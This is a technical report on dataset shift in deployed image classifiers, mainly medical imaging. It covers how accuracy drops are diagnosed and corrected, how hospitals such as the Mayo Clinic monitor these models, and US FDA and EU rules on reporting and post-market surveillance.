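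Besides coverage, the method requires a diagram of which variables affect which, and recorded values for every variable in the diagram. The diagram supplies the direction of causation, which generally can't be determined from the data alone.

When a change in an unrecorded attribute lowers accuracy, the recorded attributes don't explain the whole drop. If the wildlife classifier's measured accuracy were 68% rather than 75.8%, night and fog would leave about 8 points of the drop unexplained. Something else must have changed, such as the camera or the way people label the animals.

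Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the drop in performance by type of shift, so they need no list of attributes. The three parts come from a larger share of images that are hard but familiar from training, a change in the relation between images and labels, and poor performance on images that were rare or absent in training. They separate the parts using the kinds of image that are common in both the training and deployment data.

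Suppose accuracy falls from 93% to 76%. On the kinds of image found in both the training and deployment data, it is 88% with the training data's labels and 86% with the deployment data's labels. Harder but familiar images account for 5 points of the drop, changed labels for 2, and unfamiliar images for 10. A developer can therefore look among the images that were rare in training, but this breakdown doesn't identify what they have in common.

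### Attributes without a word

All the methods that produce words are limited by their vocabulary. CB-SLICE can only name concepts that someone has labelled, and Gare and colleagues' profiles can only use words from a list of about 600 attributes. Those attributes mostly suit descriptions of people, and the list was a poor fit for distinguishing species. No general list would contain "scanner software version 1.8", the change that caused Mia's extra recalls. The closest match might be "sharp" or "grainy", if CLIP registered the difference at all. Checking the technical details stored with the images is quicker and worth doing first.

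The word a method picks out can also describe an attribute that only tends to occur with the one responsible. Liu and colleagues extended Domino to use radiology reports and image records. In the test where they had flipped labels on front and back views, the word that stood out in the weak slices was "portable". The cause was the viewing direction, but portable machines usually take X-rays from the front, so a developer who took the word literally might have blamed the machines.

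Tests of these methods use everyday photographs, portraits, driving scenes and chest X-rays. There is no comparable evidence for camera traps, satellite images or factory inspection, where a general vocabulary probably fits less well.

### Many guesses from few images

When a developer searches many groups for the worst one, some group will usually score low by chance. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images in every group, and a developer sorts 750 labelled images into 15 groups of 50. Accuracy in the worst group will be about 83% on average, which a developer who expected 90% could easily mistake for a weakness.

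Small samples also make the clusters unstable. Liu and colleagues used test sets of 300 images, with 20% from the weak group. When the training labels were wrong and the clusters were based only on the image records, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. Raising the weak group's share to 30% improved the results for every input type they tried.

The usual protection against chance findings is to split the labelled images in two, search for slices in one half and measure the classifier's accuracy on those slices in the other. A developer who tests 20 explanations on the second half should also use a stricter significance level, such as the Bonferroni-corrected 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. VisDiff's t-test at the 5% level protects less, because about one in twenty phrases that describe no real difference will pass it.

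### Real differences that do no harm

An attribute that has changed may explain little of a drop in accuracy. Suppose VisDiff identifies snow as more common in the new images, and the share of snowy images has risen from 5% to 35%. If the classifier is right on 89% of snowy images and 91% of the others, multiplying the change in share by the accuracy gap, as for the rare groups earlier, gives a drop of 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 points. If total accuracy has fallen by 10 points, the main cause is something else.

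Labelling 100 images with snow and 100 without would be enough for this check. The measured gap would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the true gap could be as large as 10 points. Even then, snow would explain only about 3 points of the drop.

Once an attribute that matters has been found, one still has to find out why it changed. A wildlife camera may send more dark pictures because its flash is failing, in which case a repair would restore the old mix of pictures, or because the nights are longer, which nobody can change. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish between changes in the population and faults in the data pipeline, which can produce the same shift. They reproduce each kind of change on labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would recover. In experiments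 on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates. Their example is predicting which customers will leave a company, which doesn't involve images, but the same distinction applies to the camera.

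## What corrects the errors once a shift is found?

The remedy depends on what the shift has affected. If a classifier still ranks images in the right order and only its scores have changed, developers can correct the scores without retraining the network. If the ranking has got worse, the network needs further training. If the meaning of the labels has changed, someone has to relabel images first.

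| What changed | Remedy | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores moved but the ranking held, often after a new scanner or software update | Reset the threshold or align the scores | Recent images from the site |
| Some classes became more or less common | Reweight the class probabilities | An estimate of the new frequencies |
| A rare group became common, or a shortcut stopped working | Rebalance the training data or retrain the last layer | Usually attribute labels |
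| A new kind of image appeared | Train on more varied images | New images, usually with labels |
| The correct labels changed | Relabel and retrain | New labels |

Where the change itself can be undone, that is often simpler than any of these.

### Resetting the operating threshold

If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount cancels the effect. Developers don't know the amount in advance, so they choose a target, such as flagging 5% of healthy patients, and look for the threshold that meets it on recent images from the site.

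Resetting a threshold requires a fairly large sample. With 500 images from healthy patients, a threshold meant to flag 5% of such images will actually flag between 3% and 7%. With 2,000 images, the range narrows to between 4% and 6%. When the developers of Google's mammography system reset its thresholds at two London services, recall rates fell at both but met the target at only one.

*RAISE* (2023), a guide to using AI in radiology, recommends tracking sensitivity and specificity and adjusting thresholds periodically in consultation with medical leaders. It adds that regulations in some places currently do not allow fully automatic, continuous recalibration.

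### Correcting for a new prevalence

Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction. Let p(k|x) be the classifier's probability for class k, and let w(k) be the frequency of class k in deployment divided by its frequency in the data used to calibrate the classifier. The corrected probability is

p_new(k|x) = w(k) p(k|x) / Σ_j w(j) p(j|x)

where the sum runs over all classes. Take an image with a 50% probability of disease when prevalence was 10%. If prevalence falls to 1%, the weights are 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1 for disease and 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 for health, and the corrected probability is

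0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 1.1 × 0.5) = 8.3%

This matches the precision at 1% prevalence in the worked example at the start of the report. With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the images, so the AUC stays the same.

The correction changes which images are worth flagging. Suppose a clinic considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging an image is then worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1/20, or 5%. At 1% prevalence, a corrected probability of 5% corresponds to an original score of 0.37. A clinic that kept its old threshold of 0.05 would flag people whose real probability of disease was as low as about 0.5%.

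In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested such a correction on 30 medical tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and retinal photographs. They simulated deployment by removing images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Their method divides the network's scores by a constant, as temperature scaling does, and adds a separate constant for each class. It fits these constants on the validation images, weighted by w(k).

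Godau and colleagues found that recalibrating with the deployment prevalences kept the calibration error close to zero throughout, even when they supplied slightly wrong prevalences. On the two-class tasks, it cut the error rate by a quarter on average, compared with no recalibration. Temperature scaling alone was not enough, because a single constant can't favour one class over another. Thresholds tuned on the balanced development data did not transfer to the shifted data either. Among 53 publications that used the same datasets, they found only one that mentioned recalibration.

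Their simulated shifts changed only the class frequencies, so the main assumption held by design. In a clinic it may not hold, and then the correction can do harm. In the earlier example, a classifier flags 34% of images because new scanner software adds false spots. An estimate that assumes label shift puts prevalence at 30% when it is really 10%. Reweighting would raise the predicted probability of disease for a flagged image from 50% to 79%, although only 26% of flagged patients are ill.

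### Aligning scores between scanners without labels

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a correction for acquisition shift that needs no labels:

1. Record the classifier's scores on a reference set from the old scanner and on recent images from the new one.
2. For each new score, find the share of the new scanner's images that score lower.
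3. Replace the score with the one that had the same share below it on the old scanner.

If a score of 0.6 exceeds 90% of the scores on the new scanner, and 0.4 exceeded 90% on the old one, the method converts 0.6 to 0.4. The operating threshold stays the same. Each scanner gets its own conversion, so a software update on one doesn't change the conversions for the others.

The researchers trained a network on British mammograms, set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner and tested it on images from three other makes of scanner. The table shows Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

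| New scanner | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The method did not improve the index on the Siemens and GE scanners, but it largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. An alignment set of 250 women (1,000 images) was enough on all three scanners. The method also worked in simulations of a gradual scanner change and of a software update that sharpened the images, using only the previous two weeks of data.

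The method fails when prevalence has changed too, because it forces the new site to have the same share of high scores as the old one. Take a classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. At a prevalence of 10%, it flags 18% of patients. If prevalence rose to 30%, it would flag 34% without alignment, but only 18% with it. Even if all the flagged patients were ill, the classifier would find only 18 of every 30 cases, so sensitivity would fall from 90% to 60% or less. If prevalence fell to 1% instead, the aligned classifier would still flag 18% of patients, and more than 17% of healthy people would get a false alarm, up from 10%.

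If the new prevalence is known, developers can resample the reference set to match it. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes. Alignment can't fix a model that no longer ranks images correctly, because it keeps them in the same order.

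Other researchers correct the representation instead of the score. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses control regions from the same tissue slide to learn how a scanner changes the representation. The correction reduced the distance between representations of the same tissue on different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%, though simpler corrections sometimes worked about as well. A smaller distance does not necessarily mean fewer wrong diagnoses.

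### Sampling rare combinations more often

When the classifier ranks images badly because it saw too few of some kinds, the remedy has to change its training. Chen and colleagues, whose scarcity score adds up how rare an image's 20 attributes are, show the network images with high scores more often. If image i has the score r_i, the probability of drawing it is

p_i = r_i^1.2 / Σ r_k^1.2

An image with twice the score of another appears 2^1.2 = 2.3 times as often. Repeating images does little for a large network, for the same reason that weighting does, so the researchers combine the sampling with augmentation methods such as CutMix. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, so each repeat is a new picture.

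On ImageNet, a ResNeXt-50 network trained this way gained most on the rarest images:

| Test images | CutMix alone | CutMix with scarcity sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Most common 30% | 76.30% | 77.28% |
| Middle 30% | 71.14% | 72.21% |
| Rarest 40% | 30.25% | 33.79% |
| All, as published | 49.78% | 50.96% |

On most of the other datasets, the rarest images gained about 1 to 7 points. The method needs no attribute labels because CLIP supplies the tags.

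The size of these gains is doubtful. The overall figure before the change doesn't match the weighted average of the three groups, which would be 56%. The baseline is also weak, since the ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained reached 75.9% on ImageNet, and the gain may shrink on a well-trained network. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment shows better accuracy on rare pictures but doesn't test a real deployment shift.

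### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. It does this by raising the weight of high-loss groups during training. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land would count for far more than their 1.2% share.

The method needs a group label for every training image. Like other weighting methods, it also does little for a large network unless something, such as strong regularisation, stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly.

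Deep feature reweighting takes less compute because it retrains only the last layer. It is based on the idea that a network which relies on the background has usually learned something about the bird too, but gives the background too much weight in its last layer. Developers keep the representation h fixed and fit a new formula z = Wh + b on a set in which every group is equally common. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, they fit about 4,000 numbers instead of more than 20 million. If the smallest of four groups has 50 labelled images, the balanced set has 200. The method can't help if the representation has lost the relevant detail.

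### When attribute labels are wrong or missing

Developers who lack attribute labels can have a model infer them, but even a small error rate can put many wrong images in a rare group. The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land and about 1,060 of waterbirds on water. A model that mislabels 5% of backgrounds would correctly tag 53 of the 56 as being on land, but it would also put about 53 waterbirds on water into the same group. Half of the group would then show the usual background, so giving it more weight would partly reinforce the classifier's reliance on the background.

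*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes GIC, which uses the association between an attribute and the label to infer groups more accurately. Even when a method doesn't need attribute labels for training, developers often still need them on validation images to choose among the finished models.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 models. It found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class was surprisingly effective, and this method needs only class labels.

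Yang and colleagues distinguished four problems: shortcuts, rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes that are missing from training. The algorithms made classifiers more robust to some of these but not others. Reweighting can't help with a missing attribute, because there are no examples of it to weight. They also found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, such as worst-case precision. For example, a medical classifier might find more of the sick patients in a neglected group simply by flagging more people.

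### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Researchers have proposed many ways to train a classifier on several sources so that it works on a new one. Some try to make the representations of all sources look alike, and others use group DRO with each source as a group. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training in a shared framework called DomainBed, which uses seven datasets with several sources each. The study held out one source at a time for testing and trained on the others. Every method got the same number of tuning attempts, and the study trained 45,900 networks in total.

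| Method | Camera traps | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 67.0% |
| CORAL (matches the representations' means and covariances) | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 48.9% | 67.1% |
| MMD (matches the representations' distributions) | 49.3% | 66.8% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 65.5% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results of specialised methods on four datasets, probably because the researchers used a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They note that other methods might also improve with the same care, so the results don't prove that the ideas behind those methods are wrong.

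The figures above come from choosing among 20 trained versions of each classifier with images from the training sources. When the researchers chose with labelled images from the held-out source instead, the accuracy of ordinary training on the camera traps rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. That gain of 5.5 points is more than twice the best gain from any special method. The procedure is unfair as a benchmark because it uses the test source, but it may be more useful than the special methods to an ecologist who can label some pictures from a new site.

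DomainBed used a ResNet-50. Recent comparisons that start from large pretrained models are narrower, but they also suggest that the choice of starting model matters a lot. In the study of 420 models described earlier, Roschewitz and colleagues attributed the better calibration of fine-tuned models to their pretraining rather than their size.

Pretraining doesn't remove shortcuts, however. *$A^2$* (2026) tested a way to ignore backgrounds using DINOv2, a family of networks pretrained without labels. A small DINOv2 network selects part of the image, and a much larger one classifies that crop. On three of five benchmarks, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than using the large network on full images. The method needs no group labels, but it can only help when the shortcut lies outside the crop, so it would not remove a chest drain lying across a lung.

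### Retraining on images from the new site

New labelled images are the most direct remedy, and the only one for a new kind of image that the network can't handle. They are also the usual remedy for concept shift. Castro and colleagues write that a change in labelling rules may require slow recalibration of the labels or partial relabelling. They consider it impossible, without strong assumptions, to correct for a change in how a disease looks in the body.

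Retraining can cause new errors. In the camera-trap experiment described earlier, retraining on each site's own pictures lowered average accuracy by more than 20 points. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network updated on new patients loses what it had learned about rare conditions or particular groups. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing old images into the new training set, penalising large changes to the weights or freezing part of the network.

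Knowing which attributes changed may not be enough to repair a classifier. *The silent trial* describes a model that read images of obstructed kidneys and whose performance dropped sharply when it ran alongside normal care without influencing it. The patients were younger than those in the training set (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), a larger share of the obstructions were on the right side, and the images looked different despite identical processing. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney improved the AUC only slightly and left the other measures unchanged. The difference in the images may have mattered more, though this result doesn't prove it.

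### Adapting while in use

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier on the images it receives, without labels. Many methods do this by lowering the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

For two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Each update makes the network slightly more confident. This can help if most of its predictions are right, because it moves the decision boundary away from dense groups of images.

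Minimizing entropy can cause a network to collapse, giving the same answer for every image. The formula contains no true labels, and a network that does this with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. Early mistakes can also lead to later ones, because the updates increase the network's confidence in its wrong answers. If a camera trap photographs 200 deer in a row, the updates could push the classifier towards labelling everything a deer.

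*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that existing methods often become less accurate than unadapted CLIP under large shifts. Its own method was more accurate than unadapted CLIP on every type of image corruption tested. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 32.15%, compared with 30.06% for the best earlier method, so it still misclassified about two images in three. On natural shifts and changes of style, it improved the methods it was added to by only 0.56% on average.

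Adaptation is safer when it changes less of the network. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), the main network and a set of small correcting networks stay frozen, and adaptation changes only one number per correcting network, which sets how strongly that network acts. On heavily damaged CIFAR-100 images, this raised average accuracy by 16.6% for one model and 13.0% for another, and it also improved calibration. The damage was artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform with new cameras or hospitals.

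Adaptation also makes a classifier harder to check. Lowering the entropy of its predictions raises confidence whether or not accuracy has improved, so estimates of accuracy based on confidence become too optimistic. A medical device that changes its own settings raises legal problems too. Roschewitz and colleagues note that regulators may approve a plan for changes in advance, but require human oversight.

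### Withholding predictions or withdrawing the classifier

If nothing restores the accuracy quickly, the classifier can stop labeling some or all images. In the earlier example, 18% of incoming images fall below a confidence threshold. Handing those images to people would cut the classifier's error from 14.9% overall to 5% on the images it still labels. This creates extra work for people, or means a second appointment for the patient, as in the Thai eye clinics. It also doesn't catch errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

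Users can also withhold a classifier from a whole group. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* defends this on ethical grounds for populations that the training data represent poorly. These populations would go without the system at first and join a later release as "fast followers", which protects them from the first, least tested version. However, they wait longer for any benefit, and the wait ends only if somebody collects the missing data. The clinic must also record the attribute that defines the group. The make of scanner is easy to record, so it is a practical basis for withholding the classifier, as the Swiss mammography researchers suggested.

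Withdrawing a classifier completely makes sense when it is worse than whatever would replace it. A warning system with many false alarms may still be worth keeping if staff can dismiss them in seconds, as they did in Scotland. A classifier that misses cases nobody else will look for is more dangerous.

Before a withdrawn classifier goes back into use, someone has to test it on the new images. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that calls for comprehensive revalidation, while an upgrade within the same model may need only a limited check. It suggests processing some slides on both the old and new systems and comparing the final diagnostic outputs. If the outputs agree, the laboratory can phase the new system into routine use.

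## How are shifts monitored and reported in practice?

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses 17 image-analysis programs its staff developed. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the clinic has monitored them since spring 2024 and note that few, if any, other radiology departments have published such an account. Most of the programs outline organs or clean up images rather than classify them, but a classifier would need similar checks.

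### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

| Interval | What the clinic checks |
|---|---|
| Daily | Software emails staff about crashes and high memory use, and users report faulty outputs |
| Weekly | Staff review the number of runs, the failures, the scanner settings and the patients' characteristics |
| Yearly | A review covers user feedback, the causes of failures and whether the program still meets a clinical need |

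The weekly check uses control charts, which plot a measure over time against limits that mark its normal range. The limits for run counts come from earlier years, and those for scanner settings and patient characteristics come from the data used to develop the program. Staff also compare distributions with methods such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. An alert goes out when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range.

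Most of the problems that Cook and colleagues report were technical. Weekly runs of a program that traces nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the MRI images, and the routing software no longer recognised them. A program that outlines the prostate also stopped receiving images after a change to the computer systems. The clinic retired the program because it already had an alternative.

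Counting runs is an easy check, but it works poorly for programs that people seldom use. If runs are independent, a program that averages 29 a week varies by about five from week to week, so a week with no runs is a clear sign of trouble. A program that averages four a week will have a week with no runs about once a year by chance. Three of the clinic's 17 programs run only three or four times a week.

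The closest case to dataset shift involved a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck. Its developers had used only images from conventional CT scanners. The clinic then bought photon-counting scanners, a newer type that often produces larger images and thinner slices, and the program frequently crashed on their images. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the program's outline and 19 minutes with it.

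The failure rate rose through much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5%, and individual reports showed no obvious pattern. Staff found the cause only at the annual review, when they compared the settings of failed and successful runs. They stopped sending images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm to the program, and the clinic began developing a new model.

A crash is easy to count, but if the program had accepted the new images and drawn the arteries slightly wrong, a person would have had to notice the error. Cook and colleagues report no case in which the tests on scanner settings or patients revealed a loss of accuracy, so their experience is better evidence about finding lost images and crashes than about finding silent errors. For three programs, the clinic can measure errors directly by comparing the original outlines with the versions staff have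 corrected, which it keeps. A clinic could do the same for a classifier by storing the doctor's final verdict next to each output.

The choice of recorded attributes also matters. An alert for new scanner models would have missed the Scottish software update because the scanners stayed the same, so the software version has to be recorded too.

### FAMOS, a trial run at two NHS trusts

The Mayo Clinic monitors programs that it built itself, but most hospitals buy theirs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that monitors commercial products from outside. Each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary figures. The researchers simulated its use at two NHS trusts by running 898 and 564 old chest X-rays through two products. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average. Some of the researchers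 work for the company that makes the platform.

The first of FAMOS's three monitors looks for unusual images. It reduces each X-ray's representation to 27 numbers and measures how far these lie from the average. At the first trust it flagged 78 of the 898 images, most often because the patient was badly positioned. But the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, and a threshold set this way would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection, shifted or not. The monitor can find poor images for staff to check, but they can't use the number flagged to tell whether a shift has occurred.

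The second monitor tracks how often the product reports each finding, such as a collapsed lung. It uses a risk-adjusted cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each patient, a simple model estimates the probability p of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. The usual form of the chart then adds a number W to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

W = y ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

Here y is 1 if the output is positive and 0 if it is negative, and R is the multiplicative change in the odds that the chart is designed to detect. If R = 2 (a doubling of the odds) and p = 0.10, a positive output adds 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts 0.095. While the odds are unchanged, the total tends to fall by about 0.03 per image. If the odds double, it tends to rise by 0.03 per image, so a chart with an alarm limit of 3 would take roughly 100 images to raise an alarm.

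Luis and colleagues set each limit by simulating 5,000 streams without a shift, so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The charts raised four alarms at the first trust. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two findings in the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the centre of the chest. These alarms could all be chance, because the researchers ran two charts for every finding and did not correct for the number of charts. A product with 20 findings, for example, would have 40 charts and about two false alarms.

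The third monitor records how often doctors and radiographers agree with the product. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays each over ten sessions and accepted or rejected the output. Agreement stayed near 72% at the first trust. At the second, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83%. The readers there may have come to rely on the product too much, or learned when it was right. Without correct labels, the study can't distinguish the two. Agreement with people is therefore a weaker substitute for labels, because a classifier can lose accuracy while its users become more willing to accept its answers.

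The second trust has no results for the first two monitors because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers tried to extract them. They recommend that hospitals decide in advance how long to keep such data. Detecting slow shifts requires long records, and a 30-day limit would make an annual review like the Mayo Clinic's impossible.

### Testing for change and for lost accuracy

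Neither the Mayo Clinic nor FAMOS sets out a formal test of whether a product has become less accurate. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that every clinical classifier should have one. They propose separate tests for changes in the data and for lost performance, since many data changes do not reduce performance. Both tests should have a known false alarm rate.

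The performance test needs a tolerance, which the clinic chooses before it looks at any results. Dolin and colleagues describe two versions. One checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than the tolerance, and the other checks whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. For example, a classifier that drops from 95% to 88% accuracy fails the first test if the tolerance is 5 points, but passes the second if the minimum is 85%. A clinic that uses only a minimum may overlook a large drop in a very good classifier.

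They also suggest testing whether the errors have moved to different patients. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% in one half of the patients and rises from 80% to 90% in the other. Overall accuracy stays at 87.5%, so a test on it cannot detect the change, even though the first group now gets three times as many errors.

Dolin and colleagues object to letting the classifier learn continuously instead, because a model that keeps changing is hard to audit and can follow random fluctuations, becoming less accurate without anyone noticing. Their proposal depends on labels from deployment, which they acknowledge are scarce. It also assumes that the images within each period are independent, which would be wrong for a burst of pictures of the same animal. They argue for a framework but don't report a hospital's experience with it.

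### A toolkit for other kinds of image

Outside medicine, monitoring tools are easier to find than accounts of their use. DataEval's guide covers systems such as a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime pictures and then used in fog. It offers one set of tests for batches of images and another for single images, and recommends using both. DataEval can also split a stream of images into consecutive blocks and test each one, which helps show when a gradual change began.

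One of DataEval's tests limits alarms over trivial differences. It trains a network to compress and rebuild reference images, then checks whether the network rebuilds new images less accurately. With 10,000 images, an ordinary test at the 5% level would raise an alarm if the average error rose by only 0.016 standard deviations. DataEval calculates the result as if there were at most 75 images, which raises the smallest detectable change to about 0.19 standard deviations. This cap is a crude way to set a tolerance, and because the tolerance applies to changes in the images, it doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier would lose.

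The guide describes methods rather than results from a system in use. The cases here include no published account like the Mayo Clinic's for factory inspection, satellite mapping or wildlife monitoring, although the camera-trap studies come closest.

### What developers disclose before release

Monitoring is easier if developers have said where their images came from, and several reporting formats help them do so. Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019, which are short descriptions that accompany a trained model. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which do the same for a dataset. Medical journals use checklists for research papers. TRIPOD+AI covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging.

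| Document | Data sources | Subgroups | Testing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Training and evaluation data | Results by group, instrument and environment | Which test sets the developers used, and why |
| Datasheet | Who collected the data, when and with what equipment | Which groups the data identify, and their shares | Does not apply, since it describes data |
| TRIPOD+AI | Sources, settings and dates | Performance in key subgroups | Differences between development and evaluation data |
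| STARD-AI | Origin of the data and how authors divided them | Possible bias between groups | How authors chose the test data |
| CLAIM | Sources, selection criteria and division of the data | Patient characteristics in each part of the data | Results on external data |

The model card is the most useful of these for predicting acquisition shift, because it should include results by instrument. If a card for Mia had named the older Hologic scanner used for calibration, a service with the newer model would have known to check the threshold first. In the Swiss screening programme, a table of scores by scanner would have shown the radiologists that the system gave low scores to images from Philips machines.

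Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should describe differences between the development and evaluation data, which is close to listing known shifts. But the checklists mainly govern what authors report, so a paper can follow one carefully even if nobody has tested its classifier in a second hospital.

Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, recommend keeping all images of a patient on one side of the train-test split, testing on images from a later period, and testing at other institutions. Testing on later images resembles deployment more closely than a random split does, since scanners and patients will have changed. Their review also recommends reporting calibration and warns that many studies of diagnostic AI still rely on limited retrospective data and a single measure such as accuracy or AUC.

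### How often the information is missing

Audits suggest that most developers disclose little of this. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release. As mentioned earlier, very few devices report patients' race, and very few papers mention recalibration.

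These figures cover only what developers published, so the true share with a surveillance plan could be higher than 9%. But an unpublished plan is of little use to a hospital choosing a product unless the company will share it.

### Planned changes under US rules

In the United States, a company that wants to change an authorised medical device may need to submit the change to the FDA first, which makes quick corrections difficult. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance for AI devices, explains how a company can have planned changes authorised in advance. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

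A plan for a mammography classifier might allow new thresholds after a scanner update if the company uses at least 2,000 recent images from healthy women at the site and sensitivity stays above a stated minimum. Such a plan suits remedies that leave the network unchanged. It can't easily cover a shift that nobody foresaw, and it doesn't require anyone to look for one.

The FDA has also issued draft guidance that covers AI devices from design to maintenance after release and recommends what companies should include in their applications. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect changes in it. Neither the guidance nor the consultation creates binding duties, so companies' main legal duty to report problems still comes from the older adverse event reporting system.

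### Why a covariate shift doesn't fit the US database

That system feeds a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023.

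Each report describes one event, but a covariate shift is a change in a whole stream of images, with no single image at fault. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but someone has to put the cases together to see it.

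The Scottish software update shows the same difficulty. Any screening system produces false alarms, so each of Mia's extra recalls would have looked ordinary on its own. A missed cancer is more serious, but every classifier misses some, so one case doesn't reveal a shift either. The form has entries for "death", "injury" and "malfunction", but none for a change in the images.

The reports are also a poor source for counting failures. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Both reports classified as deaths involved deaths apparently unrelated to the device. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five products, and the two largest sources were a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes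 and a blood-glucose monitor, so the reports provide very little information about image classifiers.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. Covariate shift would then be reported, but only if the manufacturer knew about it, which they acknowledge won't always be the case. In Scotland, the hospital service's image files contained the dates of the update, so a report from the hospital would have been more useful than one from the company.

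### European rules

The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 comes closer to covering dataset shift. Its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance. Manufacturers must plan how they will monitor a device after release and report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could significantly change the balance of benefit and risk. They must state the statistical method and observation period in advance. A jump in false alarms could count under these rules, though somebody still has to notice it and tell the manufacturer.

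The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state the accuracy level in the instructions. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on performance after release. For an image classifier, this should include watching for dataset shift.

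Most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that some AI Act duties can be limited |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission must have published guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
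| 2 December 2027 | The main high-risk rules, including Article 15, apply to uses listed in Annex III, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

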